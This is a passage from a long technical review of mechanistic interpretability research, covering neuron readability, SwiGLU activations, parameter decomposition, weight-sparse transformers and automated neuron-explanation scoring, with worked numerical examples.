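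A weak bound can therefore mean either that the explanation is incomplete or that the proof is wasteful. Even the best-understood networks in the field, with a single layer and a task that takes one line to define, still yield guarantees this loose. The integral did recur, though. Among 151 networks with different seeds, Yip and colleagues selected the 100 whose neurons most clearly used matching frequencies, and in those the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

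### Shared tools

Researchers also reuse each other's models, data and software, which makes results easier to check. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could challenge the clock interpretation directly because the disputed networks were public. Tigges and colleagues used the sentence generator from the original indirect-object study and the 154 saved stages of training from each Pythia model. Yip and colleagues built their networks with TransformerLens, an open library for inspecting transformers. Public dictionaries such as Gemma Scope let several teams study the same latents, and Barez and colleagues released notebooks that reproduce key findings from across the field.

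These tools transfer better than the findings they produce. The same software can search a new model for circuits, but a dictionary trained on Gemma does not fit another model's activations. Sharing tools and dictionaries also concentrates research on a few small models. Tigges and colleagues could not tell whether their results were specific to Pythia, partly because there were few comparable model families.

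### Which level recurs?

Algorithms carry over most reliably when described by their main steps. They stayed the same across seeds, model sizes and training stages, even when different attention heads carried them out, and models that had seemed to use different algorithms for modular addition turned out to share one. Features carry over less reliably, and the evidence for them depends more on how researchers match them and is much weaker across architectures. Exact circuits and individual neurons recur least, apart from a few common types such as induction heads.

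So earlier work can suggest what to look for in a new model, but researchers still have to find the parts and test them again. Earlier work may help less with harder behaviors. Nearly all the evidence comes from tasks that small models can learn, and Tigges and colleagues expect that more complex tasks may show less agreement because they allow more solutions.

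## Were neurons readable after all?

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's project to explain every neuron in GPT-2, helped persuade the field that neurons are tangled. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues instead that most neurons in modern models are readable, and that researchers misread the standard examples of tangled ones. If so, researchers could study a network's neurons directly rather than training dictionaries to find other units.

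The essay calls this a working hypothesis. Cammarata also has a commercial interest in it, because Goodfire sells interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Two famous examples

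The best-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of his essay, explains why his interpretation changed. The older method generated whatever image activated a neuron most, and it tended to add fur and whiskers because cats and dogs are common in the training photographs. The new method keeps the generated image closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron. Cammarata also looked at what lowers the neuron's value, and found that round faces, balls and wheels do, while pointed fox faces and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats raise it.

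The fireboats are good evidence for this reading, since nobody would expect a neuron for cats and cars to respond to them. Cat legs also activate the neuron, but they are less obviously V-shaped. A stricter test would check whether the neuron responds to all kinds of V shapes and to little else. Most explanations of language-model neurons failed a similar test in 2023.

The other example was the car signal that seemed to spread over several dog neurons. Cammarata now describes these neurons as detectors of things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as many photographed cars and dogs do. Also, if the network had stored the car signal across the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to combine their outputs to recover it, and Cammarata reports that none does. Cammarata never saw another circuit like it and knows of no published one.

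This removes the example that introduced superposition to the field, but other evidence remains. The toy models still show that networks can store features in superposition, and the early layers of language models seem to represent word sequences with combinations of neurons.

### Neurons that grow offshoots

Some neurons do respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata explains this as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends what it responds to in small, sensible steps. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone describes an image neuron that first responded to yellow rapeseed flowers and came to respond to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli.

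The pairing of concepts reflects how the neuron developed if recursive generalization is right, but under superposition we can learn almost nothing from it, because the network could have paired them in many other ways that work almost as well. People can link nearly any two concepts by a chain of associations after the fact, so a better test is the order of events in training. If recursive generalization is right, "diy" should appear before "do it yourself". Cammarata has watched neurons grow during training and reports that the pattern holds everywhere examined so far. Researchers could also ask people to link randomly paired concepts and measure how often they find an equally convincing chain.

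Even if the explanation is right, someone who knows only that a neuron detects "iy" would not predict that it fires on "do it yourself". Recursive generalization makes such responses easier to understand, but only after researchers have found them.

### A cleaner image classifier

Cammarata attributes much of the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's neurons to its architecture. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. In the smaller versions, a single neuron responds to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones separate neurons respond to particular kinds.

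Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch to see whether the shortage would force single neurons to respond to unrelated things. According to Leiphone, all ten were readable, and one responded to curves and rings that had previously been split among ten separate detectors.

This is a weaker test of superposition than it seems. In the toy models, features share dimensions only when they are rare, but curves appear in nearly every photograph. The theory therefore doesn't predict that a network would mix curves with unrelated features, however few neurons it has. A better test would reduce the number of neurons in a layer that handles thousands of rare features, such as people's names in a language model.

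By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, an older image classifier. It found that explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to interpret than ones based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This fits Cammarata's view that early architectures were the problem. But it also suggests that readable neurons depend on the architecture, so the next design may not have them.

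A better architecture could make neurons readable without changing how many features the network stores. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can be perpendicular and still not line up with neurons. Suppose two neurons store just two features, in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features, even though two neurons are enough to represent them separately. Rotating the features to (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each its own neuron.

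### The two poles of a language-model neuron

For language models, Cammarata's estimates count neuron "poles", because neurons in most current models can have large negative values as well as large positive ones. This follows from a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream x:

g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

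The neuron then adds a × w_out to the stream, where w_out is a direction fixed by training. SiLU leaves a large positive g almost unchanged and turns a large negative one into nearly zero, so g acts as a gate. If g = 3 and u = 2, the activation a is 5.7. If u is −2 instead, a is −5.7, and the neuron pushes the stream in the opposite direction. If g is −3, the gate is nearly closed, and a is only about 0.3 in size whether u is 2 or −2. Positive and negative activations can occur on quite different text, so researchers describe them separately.

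In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles mainly do one thing, though many also respond to a few things close to it. About 7% do two related things, and researchers can't yet explain the other 2% to 4%. Results were similar for models with up to trillions of parameters.

These figures look very different from those of 2023, when the median neuron in a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 and the readable share was 1.7% by OpenAI's most generous measure. The models and tools have improved since then, but the standard has also changed. The 2023 rater read text that activated each neuron weakly as well as strongly. Cammarata acknowledges that the new percentage depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.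 Some of its seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the analysis tool had missed because it covered only earlier text.

Cammarata considers the percentage a rough indication. Applying the 2023 rating method, including weak activations, to a modern model could show how much of the improvement comes from the models themselves.

### How many neurons does a token need?

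One can ignore weak activations if the model doesn't need them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Cammarata is a coauthor, and Tigges also led the earlier study of circuits in the Pythia models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Each layer also has a shared expert that is always on.

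In each layer, the chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons. The researchers kept the 320 (7.8%) with the strongest activations on each token and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

The paper calls this effect modest, but it may not be small when measured in training compute. If loss again follows the invented curve 1.7 + 0.3 × C^(−0.15), where C is relative training compute, a 2.9% rise takes the largest model's loss from 2.00 to about 2.06. A model trained with roughly 31% of the compute would have the same loss, so the discarded activations may be more than noise.

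*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons other models need. It tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Seventeen were dense, meaning they have no experts and run every neuron on every token. In all four dense families, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold.

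| Dense family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Approximate rise per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 49% |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 35% |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 18% |

The number still grows, though more slowly than the models do. The comparison probably understates this growth, because the same percentage increase in loss is equivalent to losing a larger share of a better model's training compute. On the invented curve, a 2.9% increase in loss is equivalent to losing about half the training compute of a model trained with 1% of the largest model's compute, and about 69% of the largest model's.

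These numbers also weaken the case for reading only the strongest activations. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the average neuron is needed on about one token in five. A description that covers only its top few percent of activations would leave out most of the tokens where it is needed.

Goodfire's model looks sparser partly because the researchers left the shared expert untouched and didn't count its neurons. When inneratom-ai included them, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. If all the active neurons were ranked together instead, 12% were enough to stay within the limit.

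The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. It sends each expert certain kinds of token, so an expert's neurons may respond to few distinct tokens because they receive few. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They had not yet repeated this on Goodfire's model, where they think the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

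These figures don't measure how many kinds of mechanism a model uses. The largest Gemma 3 model might use 286,000 neurons per token in a few familiar ways, or in thousands of new ones. But the list of neurons needed to explain a single prediction is longer in a larger model.

### Grouping by role

A neuron may activate for the same reason on texts that a person would consider unrelated. Tigges and colleagues therefore traced which earlier neurons cause each activation and which later ones use it. They grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, and the rest had only a few. One neuron mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers concede that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

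AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is easier than distinguishing those passages from near misses, such as passages about Utah for a neuron that responds to Colorado.

Simulation is a harder test. A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token from the description, and the researchers replaced the real values with these predictions. This recovered 73% of the recoverable increase in loss from ablating the neuron. If the recoverable increase was 0.008, for example, the predictions recovered about 0.006.

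Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text. This is probably the best evidence for the descriptions, because one that only summarized the examples would not help much in writing stronger ones.

A high explanation score supports the claim that neurons are natural units only to the extent that random directions score lower. Any direction in a network's activations has some text that activates it most, and an AI model can often write a plausible description of that text. Automatic explanations had even scored well for dictionaries trained on language models with random weights. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random-direction baselines.

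The choice of text matters as well. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), LessWrong user testingthewaters points out that researchers want interpretability most when a model encounters something unfamiliar. The essay calls for tests on patterns the model must learn within the prompt, strings of random words, tokens known to cause strange behavior, system prompts and jailbreaks. It also proposes that an explanation should, at a minimum, help us predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does.

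### What a neuron adds

A neuron can fire on many kinds of text, but it can only add a multiple of one direction to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used this to revisit three objections to studying neurons. Their work, done in a fellowship program at Anthropic, gives the case for neurons some support from outside Goodfire.

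The most familiar objection to reading individual neurons is that they fire on unrelated inputs. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, though it seems to mix unrelated concepts if one reads only the text that activates it. An automatic description of when the neuron fires had not mentioned the name. Shone and Dunlap read what neurons add with a tool called the J-lens, which expresses a direction as words. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

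This helps with the problem that made polysemantic neurons hard to study in *Zoom In*, where a weight between two neurons with five meanings each stood for 25 possible connections. If the first neuron always adds the same thing, only the second neuron's five meanings remain. But the 1% figure doesn't measure how many neurons fire for unrelated reasons, so it can't confirm Cammarata's 90%. Someone using the John neuron to detect Bible passages would still get false positives from discussions of passwords.

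Another objection is that a direction might mean one thing early in a model and something else later. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. If this holds generally, researchers don't need a separate vocabulary for each layer.

The remaining objection is that some facts seem spread over many neurons. The researchers partly agreed with the critics, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This makes the list of neurons readable, though being related to the fact is a fairly weak requirement. Neurons for Texas, cities and government could all be active on a question about the capital of Texas without showing how the model arrives at Austin.

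In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tested whether neurons are useful. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they add, without training a dictionary or labeling examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers, much as dictionary latents had. The neurons also steered the model's behavior about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models given additional training. The method is useful given how little it requires, whether or not neurons are a model's natural parts.

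### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

Neurons can be readable even if there is superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained models that use nearly all their capacity.

One of Linsefors's reasons is that the stream has far fewer entries than the model has neurons. Every layer writes to the same stream, so a model with 60 layers and the usual four neurons per layer for each entry has 240 neurons per entry in total. The neurons' output directions therefore have to overlap, even if every neuron has just one job.

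Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. The toy constructions in which a layer computes far more features than it has neurons work only when few features are present at once. A method that breaks the weights into parts has also found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. This evidence depends on the method finding the right parts, whereas the argument from space depends only on the sizes of the residual stream and the layers.

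A crowded stream makes connections between neurons hard to read. Before any rescaling, an earlier neuron j changes the gate reading of a later neuron i by

a_j × (w_gate,i · w_out,j)

The dot product is a fixed connection strength, but it may be nonzero only because the two directions happen to overlap. Suppose 10,000 earlier neurons are each active with a strength of 1, and their output directions are random in a stream with 5,000 entries. Each overlaps with the later neuron's gate direction by about plus or minus 0.014. Together the overlaps typically add up to a total of about 1.4 in size, while a single perfectly aligned neuron would contribute 1. Real directions aren't random, and training can make some of the overlaps cancel, but the strength of one connection doesn't show whether it matters.

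Connections between features have the same problem, and two features that never occur together can still be strongly connected. Even if neurons were readable, researchers would still need to find out which connections matter. To do this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it changes the output and whether the change helps.

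### From neurons to combinations

The most direct evidence that readable neurons can form readable mechanisms came before Cammarata's essay. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as latents, and built a procedure that traces circuits through MLP neurons without a dictionary or transcoder. The team at the research lab Transluce, which had released an early version in November 2025, also showed that such circuits can be faithful, as inneratom-ai acknowledge. These circuits have an advantage over attribution graphs built on transcoders because their parts belong to the original model. But each circuit still explains one selected behavior, and sparse circuits can contain many parts.

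Small error rates in the descriptions also compound. If each description has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that 20 neurons in a circuit all have correct descriptions is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Cammarata estimates that 97% of neurons in some small, closely studied samples aren't arbitrary mixtures. If descriptions were right that often, the chance would be 54%. An account of a circuit might survive a few wrong descriptions, but describing 90% of neurons correctly doesn't necessarily explain 90% of the model's behavior.

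Correct descriptions might not be enough either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained two steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behavior. Each vector worked for its own task, but their sum steered the model toward an unrelated one. A single vector could also steer the model toward four different tasks, depending on its strength. These results show that we can know what two directions do separately without knowing what they do together. But Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so neurons may not combine this strangely in normal use.

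This gap explains much of the disagreement about Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Potts was responding to the essay, before the companion paper added measurements. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture.

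In the same summary, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right. Having a label for nearly every neuron would be like having a dictionary definition for nearly every word in a book, which is far from understanding the book's argument. But we can't use Hilton's figure to measure progress without knowing how Hilton counts inner workings.

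Cammarata acknowledges that some readers took the claims too far, and that we still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter. Goodfire's simulation test could help answer this if researchers extended it from single neurons to many at once. Ablating one neuron usually does little harm, so an imperfect description can repair most of it. If a model still worked with thousands of neurons replaced by predictions from their descriptions, on text nobody had chosen for the purpose, that would be much stronger evidence that the descriptions capture what the neurons do together.

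## Do weight-based methods and sparse models give simpler parts?

Neurons and dictionary latents both describe a model's activations. A good account of its weights would apply to all inputs, even untested ones. Researchers have looked for simple parts in the weights by splitting an ordinary model's weights into pieces and by training new models with far fewer weights to explain.

### What counts as a part of the weights

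Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into a sum of components, chosen so that as few as possible are needed for each input. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Dan Braun and colleagues defined a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description of its behavior, averaged over the training data.

The pentagon network stores five features in two dimensions. Its first step is h = Wx, where W has one column per feature. We can write W as the sum of five tables, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. If only feature 1 is present, we can remove every table except the first without changing h. These five tables are the correct parts of this step, even though the features overlap in h. The 2025 method recovered the features of toy networks that use superposition and found known mechanisms spread over several layers.

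Components can add up to the right weights without being real parts of the network. Suppose we write a single weight of 1 as 1 + 1 − 1 and claim that the first component handles strong inputs and the second handles weak ones. If we keep only the component that supposedly handles each input, the output is always correct, even though the network has no such division. Parameter decomposition excludes this case by requiring the output to stay correct when any combination of the components not needed for an input is removed. Here, removing only the −1 makes the weight 2 and the output wrong.

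This rule is meant to prevent feature splitting, but it doesn't exclude absorption. Suppose a layer responds to "starts with S" (direction s) by writing A, and to "is the word 'short'" (direction w) by writing B. The true components are A sᵀ and B wᵀ, and "short", with activation s + w, needs both. But the same weights also equal

A (s − w)ᵀ + (A + B) wᵀ

Now "short" needs only the second component, because the first gives 1 − 1 = 0, while other S words need only the first. The unneeded component contributes nothing, so it passes the removal test at any strength. The absorbed version would therefore score better under a method that rewards using few components, as it does with a dictionary.

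### From toy networks to a language model

In the original method, each component was as large as the whole network, so 10,000 components for a network with 28 million weights would take 280 billion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) split each weight matrix into much smaller pieces, each defined by two lists of numbers. It also replaced gradient-based estimates of which components matter with tests that remove random amounts of them. The new method was less sensitive to its settings, but the networks it decomposed were only slightly larger than before.

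Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a full language model at Goodfire. Their version, called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece, or subcomponent, measures how far an activation points along v_c and writes that multiple of u_c. Δ is whatever the pieces leave over. A separate network predicts the importance g_c of each subcomponent at each token, from 0 to 1. VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a number between g_c and 1, so one with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength. Leaving out the constants that balance the terms, training minimizes

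L = D_random + D_worst + Σ_c g_c^p + F + ‖Δ‖²

D_random is how far the model's output moves when the multipliers are random, and D_worst is how far it moves when an optimizer chooses them to maximize the change. The third term, in which p is a positive constant, keeps the number of important subcomponents low. F penalizes subcomponents that are important on many tokens, which discourages combining unrelated functions in a single subcomponent.

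The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embedding. VPD had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000, the count behind Linsefors's argument that neurons lack superposition. An average token needed 205. The loss depended on what the researchers did with the rest:

| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
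| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

Bushnaq and colleagues compare these figures with the 10% for the GPT-4 dictionary, which replaced only one layer. The comparison favors VPD, but it is rough because a small model has fewer rare abilities to lose than GPT-4 does.

The worst-case test is much less reassuring. The output's divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful multipliers, and 40 after 320 steps. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so the altered model was confidently wrong. Goodfire's team would like more robustness, but not complete robustness, because an optimizer can exploit slight interference from parts that hardly matter. They concede in a footnote that such parts are somewhat involved in the output,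 and that leaving them out makes a description mostly, not completely, faithful.

### Fewer splits, but new choices

When Bushnaq and colleagues varied VPD's capacity eightfold, the number of live subcomponents, the number active per token and the reconstruction quality all stayed about the same. Transcoders trained on the same model used more latents as they grew, and a further check showed that the extra latents were mostly splits of those in smaller transcoders. This is good evidence that some of the growing detail in earlier catalogues came from the method used to build them.

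Weight-based parts can also combine what other methods count separately. In the second layer, several attention heads attend to recent tokens, and one pair of subcomponents produces this behavior in all of them. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. The heads still seem to carry different information forward, so they aren't simply copies.

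VPD doesn't make individual parts much easier to read. An AI judge had to pick out the one text that didn't activate a part. It did about as well with VPD's subcomponents as with ordinary transcoder latents, once the researchers ignored very low importances. One subcomponent on the path from "princess" to "her" responds both to women's names and to scientific text.

The method also replaces the choice of dictionary size with choices about how hard to search for harmful removals, how to measure a part's simplicity, and how to group subcomponents that belong to one mechanism. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a team member said VPD would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if all of them were used on every token.

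Searching for harmful multipliers also adds computation to every training step, and the paper lists better compute efficiency among the improvements needed for larger models. The team still called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in its LessWrong announcement (2026). The 32-billion-parameter model Cammarata audited is almost 500 times the size of the one the team decomposed.

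### Six parts or 150?

Given "The princess lost", the original model predicts "her" as the next word with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction in two ways. One search required only that the selected subcomponents still make the prediction with everything else removed, and six were enough. Four carried the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other two detected that "lost" often precedes a pronoun. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

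The model relies on more than six parts to predict "her". When an optimizer chose which of the other parts to leave on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, because the six parts favor "her" but can't suppress the pathways that favor other words. A search that allowed for such interference kept 150 subcomponents, and even then the worst case lowered the probability to 0.443.

Some of the 150 parts also appear in the graph for another prompt. The graph for "The prince lost his crown" had 160 parts, 95 of which were also in the princess graph at the same positions. The six-part explanation for the prince also predicted "his" when the researchers ran it on the princess prompt, which suggests the male pronoun is the model's default.

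Short explanations can still be useful for changing a model. The researchers rewrote one subcomponent so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. But conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, and the researchers had chosen emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to handle only emoticons.

### Training with most weights at zero

Even if an ordinary model needs 150 parts for one pronoun, the task itself may not require that many. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They lowered the number kept over the first half of training, from all the weights to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also limited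 how many activations could be nonzero, usually to a quarter of those at each location.

The researchers trained the sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each a simple choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that kept the loss below a target when they replaced all other nodes with their average values. A node is a neuron, an attention channel or a single entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

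In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The full circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron activates on either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string, where a positive value favors a double mark and a negative one favors a single mark.

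Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 in ten tokens but only 0.05 in 40 tokens, which is less than the 0.1 that one bracket gives in ten tokens. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The full sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than circuit size that sparse and dense models may share a mechanism.

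### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of similar ability, in training and in use, partly because chips are faster at multiplying dense blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion on the more flexible units that scattered weights usually require. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the extra compute "a terrible cost", but says weight sparsity guarantees that weights don't interfere with each other.

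To explain existing models, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. Training rewarded the pair for giving the right output even when the computation started in one model and finished in the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into a four-layer dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. These experiments show that a readable signal in the sparse model can control the dense model's output, but they don't show that both models use the same circuit.

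Barez and colleagues also list other kinds of models built for interpretability, including ones with sparse features or sparse attention, and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single number. Researchers can also use a tool called Tracr to compile a program they wrote into transformer weights, so they know the mechanism in advance. These compiled models are useful for testing methods but can't show what training would produce.

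### Are the small circuits really there?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories, but counted nodes instead of connections. Gao and colleagues had counted connections, which favors sparse models almost automatically. If 20 channels feed ten neurons, a dense model has 200 connections between them, but a sparse model in which each neuron connects to four channels has 40. Sparse models still had smaller circuits by Drori's count on two of three tasks, so their advantage isn't just a result of counting connections. On the third task, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

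Drori then searched for a circuit that performs a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Removing parts of a model can evidently create a new circuit as well as reveal an existing one.

Another test used sentences that mention two people, where the correct pronoun refers to the first. During the search for circuits, the two people always differed in gender, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the required loss, and many of these found circuits that failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such sentences, so it must have been using a different method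 from the circuits that failed.

Drori blames the search, not sparse training itself. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, and thinks that replacing them with their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition reported the same problem in that work and recommended testing with random or worst-case removals. Nobody knows how much of the sixteenfold difference would remain under such a test.

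In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the search by studying one weight at a time, without choosing a task. They removed a weight, found where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25%. The rule also had to work on ten new samples of text.

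By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights were interpretable in the OpenAI model and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's and 0.4% in the 70-million-parameter Pythia. The circuit search therefore doesn't fully explain the advantage of sparse training. But most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description, partly because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, not to meaning. A part can also be more complex than it looks. One neuron that seems to detect numbers has nine input weights, with separate rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

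### Does the tangle belong to the task?

The sparse models show that closing a string doesn't require a large circuit, so the larger circuits in dense models must come from how those models were trained. Dense models reach the same loss as sparse ones with a small fraction of the compute, probably in part because they share parts among tasks. Any explanation of an existing dense model still has to account for that sharing. Researchers dispute how much sharing there is, since Arora and colleagues found sparse neuron circuits in ordinary models.

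The inference is also weaker for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple for their manual explanations, and each took about a day of work. The main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of its network. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and the parts left out of the simplified explanation have another 1,217. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

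Making the models wider with the same number of nonzero weights made them more capable and their circuits smaller. But the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description captures. They propose building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3. If circuits for the same tasks stayed small in those models under worst-case removals, most of the entanglement in dense models would seem to result from training them efficiently. If circuits for harder tasks grew quickly even in the sparse models, much of the complexity would come from the tasks themselves.

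## Can automated researchers keep up with the detail?

If each circuit takes a day of human work, as in OpenAI's sparse models, nobody could work through a large model, whichever kind of part turns out to be the right one to study. Millions of parts might still be manageable if AI describes them, depending on what each description costs and how far we can trust it.

### Describe, predict, compare

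Most automated work builds on the procedure from OpenAI's 2023 project, which found so few readable neurons. A model called the explainer reads a few excerpts on which a neuron fires strongly, with the activation marked at each token, and writes a short description of the neuron. The original explainer read five excerpts of 64 tokens each, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). A second model, the simulator, sees only the description and predicts the neuron's activation at each token of other excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if unrelated.

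Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words "due by Monday July 1" are 0, 0, 4, 8 and 0. Given the description "names of months", the simulator predicts 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0. If a is the real activation at each word, p is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages (2.4 and 2), then

score = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²) = 56 / √(51.2 × 80) = 0.875

A better description, "names of months and days of the week", might lead to the predictions 0, 0, 10, 10 and 0, which score 0.92. The first description misses one of the two words that activate the neuron but still scores above 0.8, OpenAI's threshold for a well-explained neuron.

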